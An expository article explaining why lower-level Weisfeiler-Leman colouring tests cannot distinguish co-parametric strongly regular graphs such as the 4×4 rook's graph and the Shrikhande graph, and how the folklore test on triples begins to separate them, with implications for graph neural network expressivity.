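# Why Weisfeiler-Leman tests fail on strongly regular graphs, and what graph neural networks need to tell them apart

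## Strongly regular graphs and the tests that compare graphs

The Weisfeiler-Leman tests are algorithms for showing that two graphs differ. A graph is a finite set of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that each join two vertices. In a graph of a molecule, for example, the vertices are atoms and the edges are bonds. The tests come in levels. Each level colours larger groups of vertices than the level below, takes more time and memory, and separates at least as many graphs. Graph theorists developed the tests to help decide whether two graphs are the same. Machine learning researchers now also use them to describe which graphs a graph neural network, a model that takes graphs as input, can tell apart.

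Strongly regular graphs are the standard hard case for the lower levels of the Weisfeiler-Leman tests because any two vertices in such a graph look much like any other two. In the numbering usual in machine learning, 1-WL, 2-WL and 3-WL cannot separate any two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. The first test that can separate some such pairs is 4-WL.

### Comparing graphs by colouring

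Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same graph with different vertex names, meaning that some one-to-one matching of their vertices preserves both adjacency and non-adjacency. Checking a given matching is quick, but ruling out every matching is harder, since two graphs on 16 vertices already allow 16!, or about 21 trillion, of them. As of the survey *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* (Grohe and Neuen, 2020), nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm that works on all graphs or proved the problem NP-complete. The best general bound was Babai's, which for graphs with n vertices is a running time of n raised to a fixed power of log n.

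A colouring test is faster than an exact isomorphism test, but it can only prove that two graphs are not isomorphic. It assigns a colour to every vertex of both graphs (or to every pair or triple of vertices) by a rule that depends only on the edges, not on how the vertices are named. Any isomorphism must then map each vertex to one of the same colour, so isomorphic graphs have equally many vertices of each colour. If the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If the counts agree, the graphs may be isomorphic, or the rule may be too coarse to distinguish them.

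The simplest useful rule colours each vertex by its degree, the number of its neighbours. Colour refinement, also known as 1-WL, goes further and repeatedly recolours each vertex by the colours of its neighbours until nothing changes. It still cannot distinguish a cycle of six vertices from two separate triangles. Every vertex in both graphs has two neighbours, so all the vertices start with the same colour and still share a colour after every round, even though only the cycle is connected. The same happens with any two graphs of equal size in which all vertices have the same degree. An obvious next step is to colour pairs of vertices instead of single ones, but strongly regular graphs are exactly the graphs on which this gains nothing.

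### The definition and what it forces

A strongly regular graph with parameters srg(n, d, λ, μ) has n vertices, each with d neighbours. Any two adjacent vertices have exactly λ neighbours in common, and any two non-adjacent vertices have exactly μ. Two strongly regular graphs with the same four parameters are called co-parametric.

The pentagon is the smallest interesting example. Each of its five vertices has two neighbours, adjacent vertices share none, and non-adjacent vertices share one, so it is an srg(5, 2, 0, 1). The vertices of the Petersen graph are the ten two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and two subsets are adjacent when they have no element in common. The subset {1, 2} has three neighbours, {3, 4}, {3, 5} and {4, 5}. Adjacent subsets such as {1, 2} and {3, 4} have no common neighbour, because only the element 5 is left and a vertex needs two elements. Non-adjacent subsets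 such as {1, 2} and {1, 3} have exactly one, {4, 5}. The Petersen graph is therefore an srg(10, 3, 0, 1).

The four numbers constrain each other through the identity

d(d − λ − 1) = (n − d − 1)μ.

The identity comes from counting the edges between the neighbours and non-neighbours of a vertex v in two ways. Each of the d neighbours has d edges, of which one goes to v and λ go to the neighbours it shares with v. The remaining d − λ − 1 go to non-neighbours, so the total is d(d − λ − 1), the left-hand side. Each of the n − d − 1 non-neighbours shares μ neighbours with v and so has μ of these edges, which gives the right-hand side, (n − d − 1)μ. For the Petersen graph, both sides equal 6. The identity is necessary but not sufficient, since the parameters (21, 10, 4, 5) satisfy it, with 50 on each side, but no such graph exists.

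Disjoint copies of a complete graph (a graph in which all vertices are adjacent) meet the definition trivially, as do their complements, which have edges exactly where the original graphs have none. Andries Brouwer's reference page *Strongly regular graphs* excludes them by requiring 0 < μ < d. That leaves only four graphs on 12 or fewer vertices: the pentagon, the 3×3 grid, the Petersen graph and the Petersen graph's complement. All four have different parameters, so two co-parametric graphs of this kind must each have more than 12 vertices.

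### The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph

Fuhlbrück, Köbler and Verbitsky (2020) note in *Local WL Invariance and Hidden Shades of Regularity* that the smallest such pair has 16 vertices. Both graphs are srg(16, 6, 2, 2).

One of them is the 4×4 rook's graph. Its vertices are the cells of a 4×4 board, and two cells are adjacent if they are in the same row or column, so that a rook could move between them. Each cell has six neighbours, three in its row and three in its column. Two cells in the same row have exactly two common neighbours, the other two cells of that row. Two cells in different rows and columns also have exactly two, the remaining corners of the rectangle they span.

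The vertices of the Shrikhande graph are the 16 pairs of integers modulo 4, where 3 + 1 = 0. Two pairs are adjacent when they differ by ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1) or ±(1, 1). The graph forms a triangular grid wrapped into a torus, so each vertex has six neighbours. S. S. Shrikhande discovered it in 1959. It has since appeared in several areas of mathematics, and *The Shrikhande Graph* (Cameron, Lakshmanan S. and Vijayakumar, 2026) gives six separate constructions of it.

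To see that the two graphs are not isomorphic, look at the neighbours of one vertex and the edges among them. In the rook's graph the three row neighbours of a cell are adjacent to each other, the three column neighbours are adjacent to each other, and no edge runs between the two groups. The neighbourhood is two separate triangles. In the Shrikhande graph the neighbours of (0, 0), taken in the order

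(1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (3, 0), (3, 3), (0, 3),

form a ring: each is adjacent to the next, the last is adjacent to (1, 0), and no other edges run among them. The neighbourhood is a 6-cycle. Both graphs look the same from every vertex, so the choice of vertex does not matter. An isomorphism would have to carry a vertex's neighbours, with all their edges, onto the neighbours of its image, and no matching turns two triangles into a 6-cycle.

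Since λ = 2, each of the six neighbours of a vertex is adjacent to exactly two of the others, so the neighbours must form either a single ring or two triangles. These are the same two graphs that colour refinement failed to distinguish above. The larger graphs also differ in their non-adjacent pairs. In the rook's graph, the two common neighbours of a non-adjacent pair are never adjacent to each other, whereas in the Shrikhande graph they are adjacent for six of the nine non-neighbours of (0, 0).

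A single operation turns one graph into the other without changing the parameters. It starts with the four diagonal cells of the board, no two of which are adjacent. Each of the other twelve cells is adjacent to exactly two of them, one in its row and one in its column. For each of these twelve cells, the operation deletes those two edges and joins the cell to the other two diagonal cells instead. This replaces 24 of the graph's 48 edges, but every vertex keeps its degree and every pair of vertices keeps its number of common neighbours. The result is the Shrikhande graph, as Brouwer records on the page *Shrikhande graph*.

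Comparing eigenvalues does not help either. Let A be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j when vertices i and j are adjacent and a 0 otherwise. The entries of A² count walks of two steps, so for a strongly regular graph

A² = dI + λA + μ(J − I − A),

where I is the identity matrix and J the matrix of all ones. Every eigenvalue x apart from d must then satisfy x² = (λ − μ)x + (d − μ). For srg(16, 6, 2, 2) this reduces to x² = 4. The diagonal of A is zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero, and that fixes how often each one occurs: 6 once, 2 six times, −2 nine times, in both graphs. The same argument works for any co-parametric pair.

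### How many graphs share their parameters

Shrikhande proved in 1959 that the rook's graph is the only graph with its parameters for every board size except 4×4, where the Shrikhande graph is the only other one, giving the 16-vertex pair. The number of graphs sharing the same parameters can be much larger outside this family. The 6×6 rook's graph is the only srg(36, 10, 4, 2), but there are 32,548 graphs with parameters srg(36, 15, 6, 6). On this contrast, Ihringer (2020), in *Switching for Small Strongly Regular Graphs*, quotes Peter Cameron's description of strongly regular graphs as lying "on the cusp between highly structured and unstructured".

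The figure of 32,548 comes from a computer search that McKay and Spence each ran independently for *Classification of regular two-graphs on 36 and 38 vertices* (2001). They obtained the 36-vertex graphs by way of graphs with the related parameters srg(35, 16, 6, 8), which they built starting from the possible neighbourhoods of a vertex. Each vertex in these graphs has 16 neighbours, and each neighbour is adjacent to six of the others. Conditions on eigenvalues cut the possible neighbourhoods to 137,668, and further consistency checks left 12,699. Of these, 7,440 occur in an actual graph, compared with two for srg(16, 6, 2, 2). McKay and Spence found 3,854 different graphs with parameters srg(35, 16, 6, 8).

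There are 15 graphs with parameters srg(25, 12, 5, 6). According to Brouwer's page *Paulus-Rozenfeld graphs*, Paulus found them in 1973 without an exhaustive search, and Rozenfeld's exhaustive search that year found no others. Machine-learning researchers later made these 15 graphs into a test set, SR25. *Breaking Hard Isomorphism Benchmarks with DRESS* (Castrillo Velilla, 2026) counts 43,703 graphs in 12 families in a larger collection compiled by Spence. That collection is not complete for every parameter set it covers. McKay and Spence had found its 6,760 graphs with srg(37, 18, 8, 9) by 2001, and they suspected that more exist. Many more graphs are known for larger numbers of vertices. Ihringer started from a single srg(81, 30, 9, 12), repeatedly applied edge swaps similar to the one on the diagonal cells, and produced 16,565,438 graphs with those parameters, where the literature had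 described about 15.

Despite their regular definition, most of these graphs have little or no symmetry. Only one of the 15 graphs on 25 vertices has enough symmetry to move any vertex to any other, and two have none at all. Of the 31,490,375 graphs with parameters srg(57, 24, 11, 9) that Ihringer generated, all but 727 have no symmetry. So when a test gives every vertex of such a graph the same colour, it usually fails to separate vertices that are not interchangeable.

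### What a message-passing network computes

The most common kind of graph neural network is the message-passing network, which Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, defines as follows. Every vertex v holds a vector of numbers, its state. In each layer, an aggregation function agg turns the neighbours' states into one vector, regardless of their order, and a combination function comb merges that vector with the vertex's own state, so the new state of v is comb(state of v, agg{states of the neighbours of v}). All vertices use the same two functions, whose weights are adjusted in training. For an answer about the whole graph, a final step pools the states of all vertices. Isomorphic graphs therefore always receive the same output, as they should. However, some non-isomorphic graphs also receive the same output whatever the weights, and the network then cannot learn a quantity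 on which those graphs differ from any amount of training data. For example, colouring the vertices so that adjacent ones always differ takes four colours in the complement of the rook's graph and six in the complement of the Shrikhande graph, so a network that cannot separate the two complements must get at least one of these numbers wrong.

### One numbering for the tests

Colour refinement, which graph theorists also call naive vertex classification, has had several inventors. According to Marciuš (2024) in *Weisfeiler-Lemanov algoritam*, Weisfeiler and Leman's 1968 paper begins with this one-dimensional procedure and then moves on to a stronger algorithm that colours pairs of vertices. Babai and Mathon later extended the idea from pairs to k-tuples, which are ordered lists of k vertices.

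The literature uses the name k-WL for two ways of making that extension. Both start by colouring each k-tuple according to which of its entries are equal and which are adjacent, then refine the colours by substituting vertices w into the tuple. For each w, the folklore test, k-FWL, keeps together the k colours that result from putting w in place 1, place 2, and so on up to place k. The oblivious test, which machine learning papers usually call k-WL, collects the colours for each place separately and does not record which ones came from the same w.

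Grohe proves that for every k of 1 or more, k-FWL separates two graphs if and only if (k+1)-WL does. He also shows that 1-FWL separates the same graphs as colour refinement, so 2-WL is no stronger than 1-WL, even though it colours pairs of vertices. The folklore version achieves the same power with less storage. On a 16-vertex graph, 2-FWL stores 256 colours, while 3-WL stores 4,096.

In what follows, k-WL always means the oblivious test and k-FWL the folklore test, whichever label a source prefers.

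| Test | Folklore test of equal power | What the literature also calls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1-WL | 1-FWL | colour refinement, naive vertex classification |
| 2-WL | 1-FWL | oblivious 2-WL; no stronger than 1-WL |
| 3-WL | 2-FWL | the 2-dimensional test of 1968; "2-WL" in Grohe and Neuen and in Fuhlbrück and colleagues |
| 4-WL | 3-FWL | "3-WL" in Grohe and Neuen |

True statements about WL tests can seem to contradict each other because sources number the tests differently. Grohe and Neuen write that 2-WL cannot distinguish strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, while a machine-learning paper will state the same theorem for 3-WL. A source using the folklore numbering can also correctly state that 3-WL separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, because its 3-WL is the 4-WL of the table. Castrillo Velilla correctly equates 3-FWL with 4-WL, but describes 2-WL as succeeding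 on some families of strongly regular graphs, which is false in either numbering for graphs with the same parameters.

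## Why colouring vertices and then pairs fails

### Colour refinement on regular graphs

Let cₜ(v) be the colour that colour refinement gives to vertex v after t rounds. All vertices start with the same colour, and the update rule is

cₜ₊₁(v) = HASH( cₜ(v), {{ cₜ(w) : w is a neighbour of v }} ).

The double braces denote a multiset, a collection that ignores order but keeps repetitions, so "red, red, blue" differs from "red, blue". HASH is any rule that gives equal inputs the same new colour and different inputs different colours. When comparing two graphs, the test uses the same HASH on both so that a colour has the same meaning in each. *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* (Yang, 2026) states this convention, and the proofs below rely on it. The test stops when it reaches a stable colouring, which another round would not split further.

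The rule works well on a path of six vertices. The first round separates the two ends, which have one neighbour each, from the four inner vertices, which have two. The second round separates the two vertices next to the ends from the two in the middle. Further rounds separate no more vertices, and two vertices share a colour only if a reflection of the path swaps them.

On the path, the colours first split because the vertices had different degrees. In a regular graph, every vertex has the same number d of neighbours, and we can show by induction that all vertices always share a colour. They share one at the start. Suppose they all have colour c after round t. Then the input to HASH for every vertex is c together with d copies of c, so every vertex receives the same new colour.

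The induction also applies to two graphs together. If both are regular of degree d, HASH receives the same input at every vertex of both, so all their vertices share one colour in every round. The test can then tell the graphs apart only by their number of vertices. It therefore cannot distinguish the 6-cycle from the two triangles, or the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. In the second pair, each vertex collects six copies of the common colour in every round, so both graphs end with 16 vertices of the same colour.

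This argument does not use λ or μ, so colour refinement also fails to distinguish strongly regular graphs that agree in n and d but not in λ and μ. *On Structural Expressive Power of Graph Transformers* (2023) notes this in passing. For example, the graph whose vertices are the 36 two-element subsets of a nine-element set, with two subsets joined when they share an element, is an srg(36, 14, 7, 4). There are also graphs with parameters srg(36, 14, 4, 6). Colour refinement gives every vertex in all of these graphs the same colour.

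The same induction applies to a message-passing network on a regular graph. If all vertices start with the same state, they share one state after every layer.

### Replacing one vertex of a pair at a time

A pair of vertices carries information that a single vertex lacks, namely whether the two are adjacent. The 2-WL test uses this for its starting colours. An ordered pair (u, v) gets one of three colours, according to its type: equal (u = v), adjacent, or non-adjacent. The update is

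cₜ₊₁(u, v) = HASH( cₜ(u, v), {{ cₜ(w, v) : w any vertex }}, {{ cₜ(u, w) : w any vertex }} ).

The first multiset comes from replacing u with every vertex of the graph in turn, including u and v, and the second comes from replacing v in the same way. Unlike colour refinement, this rule does not mention neighbours, so edges enter only through the starting colours. Huang and Villar (2022) point out in *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* that the same rule applied to single vertices would collect the colours of all vertices every time and never use an edge. 1-WL therefore needs its own definition.

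Now let the graph be regular of degree d, and consider the pairs (u, w) for a fixed u. One has w = u, d are adjacent and n − 1 − d are non-adjacent. The pairs (w, v) for a fixed v split in the same way. These counts are the same for every u and v, whether u and v are equal, adjacent or non-adjacent, so all pairs of one type receive the same new colour. The round only renames the three colours, and the next round repeats the same counts.

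For both the 6-cycle and the two triangles, the counts are 1, 2 and 3, and each graph ends with 6 equal, 12 adjacent and 18 non-adjacent pairs. Huang and Villar work through this example with only two starting colours, grouping the equal pairs with the non-adjacent ones. Both graphs then have 12 pairs of one colour and 24 of the other, so the test fails in the same way. For the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, the counts are 1, 6 and 9. The test stores 256 colours for each of these graphs, where colour refinement stored 16, but it still can't tell them apart.

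The same holds for graphs that are not regular. After any number of rounds, the 2-WL colour of a pair (u, v) depends only on the type of the pair and the 1-WL colours of u and v. This is true at the start. Suppose it is true after round t. In the next round, the pairs (u, w) add how often each 1-WL colour occurs among the neighbours of u and among the other vertices. The counts among the neighbours are exactly what 1-WL uses to compute the next colour of u. The counts among the other vertices follow by subtraction from the totals for the whole graph, which are the same for every pair. The pairs (w, v) add the same information about v, so the claim holds after round t + 1.

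If 1-WL cannot separate two graphs, each colour in their stable colourings occurs equally often in both, and a red vertex has the same number of blue neighbours in either graph. Multiplying the number of red vertices by that number gives the number of adjacent red-blue pairs, so this also agrees, as does every other count that 2-WL could compare. This explains why 1-WL and 2-WL can distinguish the same pairs of graphs. Huang and Villar give a shorter version of this argument.

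### Looking at both sides of a triangle

The folklore test on pairs, 2-FWL, starts from the same three colours and stores the same number of them. Its update differs from that of 2-WL only in how it groups what it collects:

cₜ₊₁(u, v) = HASH( cₜ(u, v), {{ ( cₜ(u, w), cₜ(w, v) ) : w any vertex }} ).

In Fuhlbrück and colleagues' geometric description of this update, the test extends the pair (u, v) to every triangle (u, w, v) and classifies each triangle by the colours of its two new sides. A "triangle" here is any three vertices in order, whether or not any of them are adjacent.

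The effect is visible on the two six-vertex graphs. The table counts the vertices w for one adjacent pair (u, v) in each.

| Vertex w | Two triangles | 6-cycle |
|---|---|---|
| equal to u or v | 2 | 2 |
| adjacent to both | 1 | 0 |
| adjacent to u only | 0 | 1 |
| adjacent to v only | 0 | 1 |
| adjacent to neither | 3 | 2 |

In both graphs u has two neighbours, v and one other vertex, and 2-WL uses only this number. It does not distinguish whether u's other neighbour is also v's other neighbour, as in a triangle, or a different vertex, as in the 6-cycle. 2-FWL keeps the two colours for each w together, so after one round it gives adjacent pairs different colours in the two graphs and thus separates the graphs.

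The same round also splits the non-adjacent pairs of the 6-cycle, because vertices two steps apart have one common neighbour and opposite vertices have none. As Huang and Villar show, the 6-cycle then has four colours of pairs, one for each of the distances 0, 1, 2 and 3, while the two triangles have three. Keeping the colours together thus lets the test count common neighbours, so it no longer fails on all regular graphs of equal size and degree. In a strongly regular graph, however, this count is by definition the same for all adjacent pairs and the same for all non-adjacent pairs, so it splits neither group.

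### What the pair test collects in a strongly regular graph

The next table lists the full input of the 2-FWL update for each type of pair in an srg(n, d, λ, μ), with the values for srg(16, 6, 2, 2). It counts the endpoints u and v separately from the other vertices.

| Vertex w | Equal pair (u, u) | Adjacent pair (u, v) | Non-adjacent pair (u, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| an endpoint | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| adjacent to both | d = 6 | λ = 2 | μ = 2 |
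| adjacent to u only | 0 | d − λ − 1 = 3 | d − μ = 4 |
| adjacent to v only | 0 | d − λ − 1 = 3 | d − μ = 4 |
| adjacent to neither | n − d − 1 = 9 | n − 2d + λ = 6 | n − 2d + μ − 2 = 4 |
| all vertices | n = 16 | n = 16 | n = 16 |

The entries for an adjacent pair follow from the definition. Of the d neighbours of u, one is v and λ are shared with v, so the other d − λ − 1 are adjacent only to u. Likewise, d − λ − 1 of v's neighbours are adjacent only to v. Subtracting these two groups, the λ shared neighbours and the two endpoints from n leaves n − 2d + λ vertices adjacent to neither. For a non-adjacent pair, v is not a neighbour of u, so d − μ vertices are adjacent only to u and d − μ only to v. *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting* (2020) uses the same two cases in a proof, but its one-sided count for adjacent pairs is d − λ, which is one too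 many because it includes the endpoint. The conclusion still holds because the corrected count also depends only on the parameters.

Every entry in the table depends only on the pair's type and the four parameters. So the first round gives all equal pairs one new colour, all adjacent pairs a second and all non-adjacent pairs a third, which means the three starting colours are already stable.

Fuhlbrück and colleagues remark that the converse also holds, so the starting colours are stable only if the graph is strongly regular. If one round of 2-FWL splits none of them, then all pairs (u, u) have the same number of vertices adjacent to both entries. This number is the degree of u, so the graph is regular. All adjacent pairs also have the same number of common neighbours, λ, and all non-adjacent pairs have the same number, μ. These three conditions define a strongly regular graph, in the broad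 sense that includes trivial cases such as disjoint complete graphs of equal size. The 6-cycle is regular but not strongly regular. Its non-adjacent pairs have either one common neighbour or none, so the first round splits their colour.

Showing that the test fails to distinguish two co-parametric graphs G and H requires more than stability within each graph. We claim that after every round, the colour of a pair depends only on its type, and each type has the same colour in G as in H. This holds at the start by definition. If it holds after round t, the multiset for an adjacent pair consists of the entries in the middle column of the table, with the same colours and counts in both graphs, so HASH returns the same new colour. The same argument applies to the other two columns, so the claim holds after round t + 1.

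The test can now compare only the number of pairs of each type. A d-regular graph with n vertices has n equal pairs, nd adjacent pairs and n(n − d − 1) non-adjacent pairs, counting (u, v) and (v, u) separately. For both the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, these numbers are 16, 96 and 144. Further rounds don't change these counts, so 2-FWL cannot tell the two graphs apart, and neither can 3-WL, the oblivious test of equal power. Networks that use the same kind of update also fail, including the Provably Powerful Graph Network (PPGN), which stores a state for each pair of vertices.

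The table also shows what information the update misses. Because the update takes the vertices w one at a time, it counts two common neighbours for an adjacent pair in either graph but does not check whether those two are adjacent to each other. They are adjacent in the rook's graph, where they lie in the same row or column as the pair, but not in the Shrikhande graph. For example, the common neighbours of (0, 0) and (1, 0) in the Shrikhande graph are (1, 1) and (0, 3), which differ by (1, 2) and so have no edge between them.

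### Which strongly regular graphs the pair test separates

The proof assumed that all four parameters agree, and 2-FWL succeeds when they don't. If two strongly regular graphs differ in n or d, they start with different numbers of equal or adjacent pairs. If they agree in n and d but differ in λ or μ, the first round gives their adjacent or non-adjacent pairs different colours. For example, colour refinement could not distinguish the srg(36, 14, 7, 4) above from an srg(36, 14, 4, 6), but 2-FWL does so in one round because an adjacent pair has seven common neighbours in the first graph and four in the second.

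The test cannot separate any two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, as *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks* (2021) states for the equivalent 3-WL. The induction above uses only a family's parameters, so Castrillo Velilla's claim that the test succeeds on some families cannot be true. The test separates none of the 105 pairs formed by the 15 graphs with parameters srg(25, 12, 5, 6), and none of the 7,424,731 pairs formed by the 3,854 graphs with parameters srg(35, 16, 6, 8).

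2-FWL separates a strongly regular graph G from every other graph when G is the only strongly regular graph with its parameters. To see why, suppose that 2-FWL cannot separate G from some graph H. After one round, all adjacent pairs in G have the same colour. Since the colour counts of G and H agree, all adjacent pairs in H have this colour too, and therefore the same number λ of common neighbours. The same reasoning applies to equal and non-adjacent pairs, so H must be strongly regular with the parameters of G. The Petersen graph and the 6×6 rook's graph are both uniquely determined by their parameters, so 2-FWL separates each from every other graph. These examples don't test whether 2-FWL can separate two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, because no second such graph exists in either case.

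2-FWL extracts only the four parameters of a strongly regular graph, however many rounds it runs. These are the number of vertices, the degree, and the number of common neighbours of an adjacent pair and of a non-adjacent pair.

### The same failure in matrix form

The identity A² = dI + λA + μ(J − I − A), given earlier, is the "adjacent to both" row of the table in matrix form. Write B for J − I − A, the matrix with a 1 for every non-adjacent pair. The rows for vertices adjacent to one endpoint or to neither then become

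AB = BA = (d − λ − 1)A + (d − μ)B,

B² = (n − d − 1)I + (n − 2d + λ)A + (n − 2d + μ − 2)B.

For srg(16, 6, 2, 2) the three identities are A² = 6I + 2A + 2B, AB = 3A + 4B and B² = 9I + 6A + 4B. Any product of the matrices I, A and B, however long, is therefore a combination of I, A and B with coefficients that depend only on the parameters. For both graphs, A³ = 12I + 16A + 12B. The diagonal entries of A³ are all 12, so 12 walks of three steps lead from each vertex back to itself. Each triangle accounts for two of these walks, one in each direction, so each vertex lies in six triangles and both graphs have 32 triangles in total.

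Dawar, Severini and Zapata (2016), in *Descriptive complexity of graph spectra*, describe this using the sets of matrices that Weisfeiler and Leman used. These sets contain I and J and are closed under addition, scaling, transposition, matrix multiplication and entry-by-entry multiplication. Every graph has a smallest such set containing its adjacency matrix. For a strongly regular graph, this set consists of the linear combinations of I, A and B. 2-FWL fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when some correspondence between their sets preserves all these operations and maps one adjacency matrix to the other. Co-parametric graphs have such a correspondence because their matrices follow the same multiplication rules.

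The same rules give co-parametric graphs the same eigenvalues. For both the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, these are 6 once, 2 six times and −2 nine times. Many spectral graph networks use the Laplacian matrix instead of A, but its eigenvalues don't distinguish the two graphs either. On a regular graph of degree d, the Laplacian is dI − A, so both graphs have Laplacian eigenvalues 0, 4 and 8, with multiplicities 1, 6 and 9.

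The eigenvalues in turn determine the parameters of a non-trivial strongly regular graph. There are n eigenvalues, counted with multiplicity, and the largest is d. The other two values, r and s, satisfy r + s = λ − μ and rs = μ − d, which gives μ and then λ. In the two 16-vertex graphs, d = 6, r = 2 and s = −2, so μ = 6 − 4 = 2 and λ = 2 + 0 = 2. Two such graphs therefore have the same eigenvalues exactly when they have the same parameters, and so exactly when 2-FWL fails to separate them. Dawar and colleagues prove this equivalence using the matrix sets just described.

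On graphs in general, however, the pair test is stronger than the eigenvalues. Dawar and colleagues prove that 2-FWL distinguishes any two graphs with different eigenvalues. It also distinguishes some graphs with the same eigenvalues. A star with four leaves and a 4-cycle with an extra isolated vertex both have the eigenvalues −2, 0, 0, 0 and 2, but even colour refinement separates them by their degrees. Conversely, the 6-cycle and the two triangles have different eigenvalues, but colour refinement cannot tell them apart.

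Balcilar, Héroux and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, discuss a harder pair of graphs, both of degree 4 and with the same eigenvalues. Neither colour refinement nor the eigenvalues can tell them apart, but a formula that multiplies A and A² entry by entry gives 6,032 for one graph and 5,872 for the other. The entrywise product keeps the number of common neighbours for each adjacent pair of vertices and sets all other entries to zero. In these graphs, that number varies from one adjacent pair to another.

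| Pair of graphs | Colour refinement | Eigenvalues | 2-FWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-cycle and two triangles | fails | separate | separates |
| star and 4-cycle with an isolated vertex | separates | fail | separates |
| the two graphs of degree 4 | fails | fail | separates |
| rook's graph and Shrikhande graph | fails | fail | fails |

Balcilar and colleagues rely on a theorem by Geerts that expresses the power of 3-WL, and hence of 2-FWL, as a list of matrix operations: matrix multiplication, transposition, the all-ones vector, turning a vector into a diagonal matrix, the trace, and entrywise multiplication. The test cannot distinguish two graphs exactly when every formula that is built from these operations and produces a single number gives the same result for both.

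This gives a second proof of the failure on co-parametric graphs. In a strongly regular graph, multiplying A entrywise by A² gives λA, so the step that separated the graphs of degree 4 only returns a multiple of A. Multiplying A by the all-ones vector gives d times that vector, and placing a constant vector on the diagonal gives a multiple of I. Every matrix the operations produce is a combination of I, A and B, with coefficients fixed by the parameters. Every formula on the list therefore has the same value for both graphs.

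### Coherent configurations

2-FWL computes a structure called a coherent configuration. This is a partition of all ordered pairs of vertices into classes that meets three conditions. First, no class contains both a pair of the form (v, v) and a pair of distinct vertices. Second, reversing every pair in a class also gives a class. Third, for any classes i, j and k, the number of vertices w with (u, w) in class i and (w, v) in class j is the same for every pair (u, v) in class k. This number, written p_ij(k), is called an intersection number.

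The last condition means that another round of 2-FWL would not split any class. Abiad, Dawar and Zapata-Fonseca (2026), in *Logical aspects of isomorphism of controllable graphs and cospectrality of distance-regularized graphs*, describe the pair test as computing the coarsest coherent configuration in which the edges form one class or a union of several. The rank of a configuration is its number of classes. A strongly regular graph has rank 3, the smallest possible for a graph with both edges and non-adjacent pairs. The entries of its table are its intersection numbers. The 6-cycle has rank 4 and the 8-cycle has rank 5, with one class for each distance between vertices, including 0.

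2-FWL fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when their classes can be matched so that edges correspond to edges and all intersection numbers agree. The condition on edges is needed because a strongly regular graph and its complement have the same configuration, with the adjacent and non-adjacent classes exchanged. 2-FWL still distinguishes the rook's graph from its complement, since each vertex has six neighbours in the rook's graph and nine in the complement.

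According to *On the automorphism groups of distance-regular graphs and rank-4 primitive coherent configurations*, Schur used coherent configurations to study permutation groups in 1933, decades before the Weisfeiler-Leman test. Weisfeiler and Leman, and independently Higman, introduced them in full generality around 1968.

The failure on strongly regular graphs is part of a larger pattern among distance-regular graphs. A connected graph is distance-regular if, for any two vertices u and v at distance i, the number of neighbours of v that are closer to u, equally far from u, or farther from u depends only on i. Connected strongly regular graphs are the distance-regular graphs in which no distance exceeds 2. Cycles are also distance-regular, and their distances can be arbitrarily large. Mančinska, Roberson and Varvitsiotis had already shown that 2-FWL fails to distinguish two distance-regular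 graphs exactly when they have the same eigenvalues.

Abiad and colleagues extend the result to distance-biregular graphs, whose vertices fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups and counts that may differ from one group to the other. One example is the complete graph on four vertices with a new vertex placed in the middle of each edge. The four old vertices form one group and the six new ones form the other. Its coherent configuration has nine classes instead of three, but the eigenvalues still determine all the intersection numbers. 2-FWL therefore cannot distinguish two such graphs with equal eigenvalues, just as it cannot distinguish the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph.

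## How colouring triples separates the graphs

### The update on triples

The folklore test on triples, 3-FWL, checks what the pair test misses: whether the common neighbours of two vertices are adjacent to each other. Each ordered triple (u, v, w) starts with a colour that records which of its three vertices are equal and which are adjacent. The update is

cₜ₊₁(u, v, w) = HASH( cₜ(u, v, w), {{ ( cₜ(x, v, w), cₜ(u, x, w), cₜ(u, v, x) ) : x any vertex }} ).

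To recolour a triple (u, v, w), the test takes each vertex x, substitutes it for u, v and w in turn, and records the colours of the three resulting triples together. In the first round, the colour of (x, v, w) shows whether x is adjacent to v and to w, and the colour of (u, x, w) also shows whether x is adjacent to u. The test therefore counts the vertices x by their adjacency to three vertices at once, whereas 2-FWL could use only two.

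Keeping the colours together matters as much as storing triples. 3-WL stores the same triples but collects the colours for each place separately. For a triangle (u, v, w), the colours for the first place give the number of vertices adjacent to both v and w, and those for the second and third places give the same count for the pairs (u, w) and (u, v). In a strongly regular graph all three counts equal λ, and none of them shows how many vertices are adjacent to u, v and w at once.

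On a strongly regular graph, the first round of 3-FWL adds only one new number to each triple, the number m of vertices adjacent to all three. The other counts follow by subtraction. In a triangle uvw, for example, u and v have λ common neighbours. One of these is w, and m others are adjacent to w, so λ − 1 − m vertices are adjacent to u and v but not to w. The numbers of vertices adjacent to just one corner of the triangle, or to none, then follow from d and n. So one round separates two co-parametric graphs exactly when, for some type of triple, the values of m occur with different frequencies in the two graphs.

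### One round on the running pair

The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph each have 560 sets of three vertices. In both graphs, 32 of these sets contain three edges, 144 contain two, 288 contain one and 96 contain none. The parameters fix these numbers, so the starting colours of 3-FWL cannot separate the graphs. The 32 triangles give 192 ordered triples, since each triangle has six orderings.

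In the rook's graph, every triangle consists of three cells in the same row or column. These cells have exactly one common neighbour, the fourth cell of that row or column, because a cell outside a row or column is adjacent to only one cell in it.

In the Shrikhande graph, the three vertices of a triangle have no common neighbour. If a vertex x were adjacent to all three vertices of a triangle uvw, then v, w and x would form a triangle among the neighbours of u. But the neighbours of u form a 6-cycle, which contains no triangle.

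The next table gives everything that 3-FWL collects for one triangle (u, v, w) in the first round.

| Vertex x | Rook's graph | Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|
| one of u, v, w | 3 | 3 |
| adjacent to all three | 1 | 0 |
| adjacent to exactly two | 0 | 3 |
| adjacent to exactly one | 9 | 6 |
| adjacent to none | 3 | 4 |
| all vertices | 16 | 16 |

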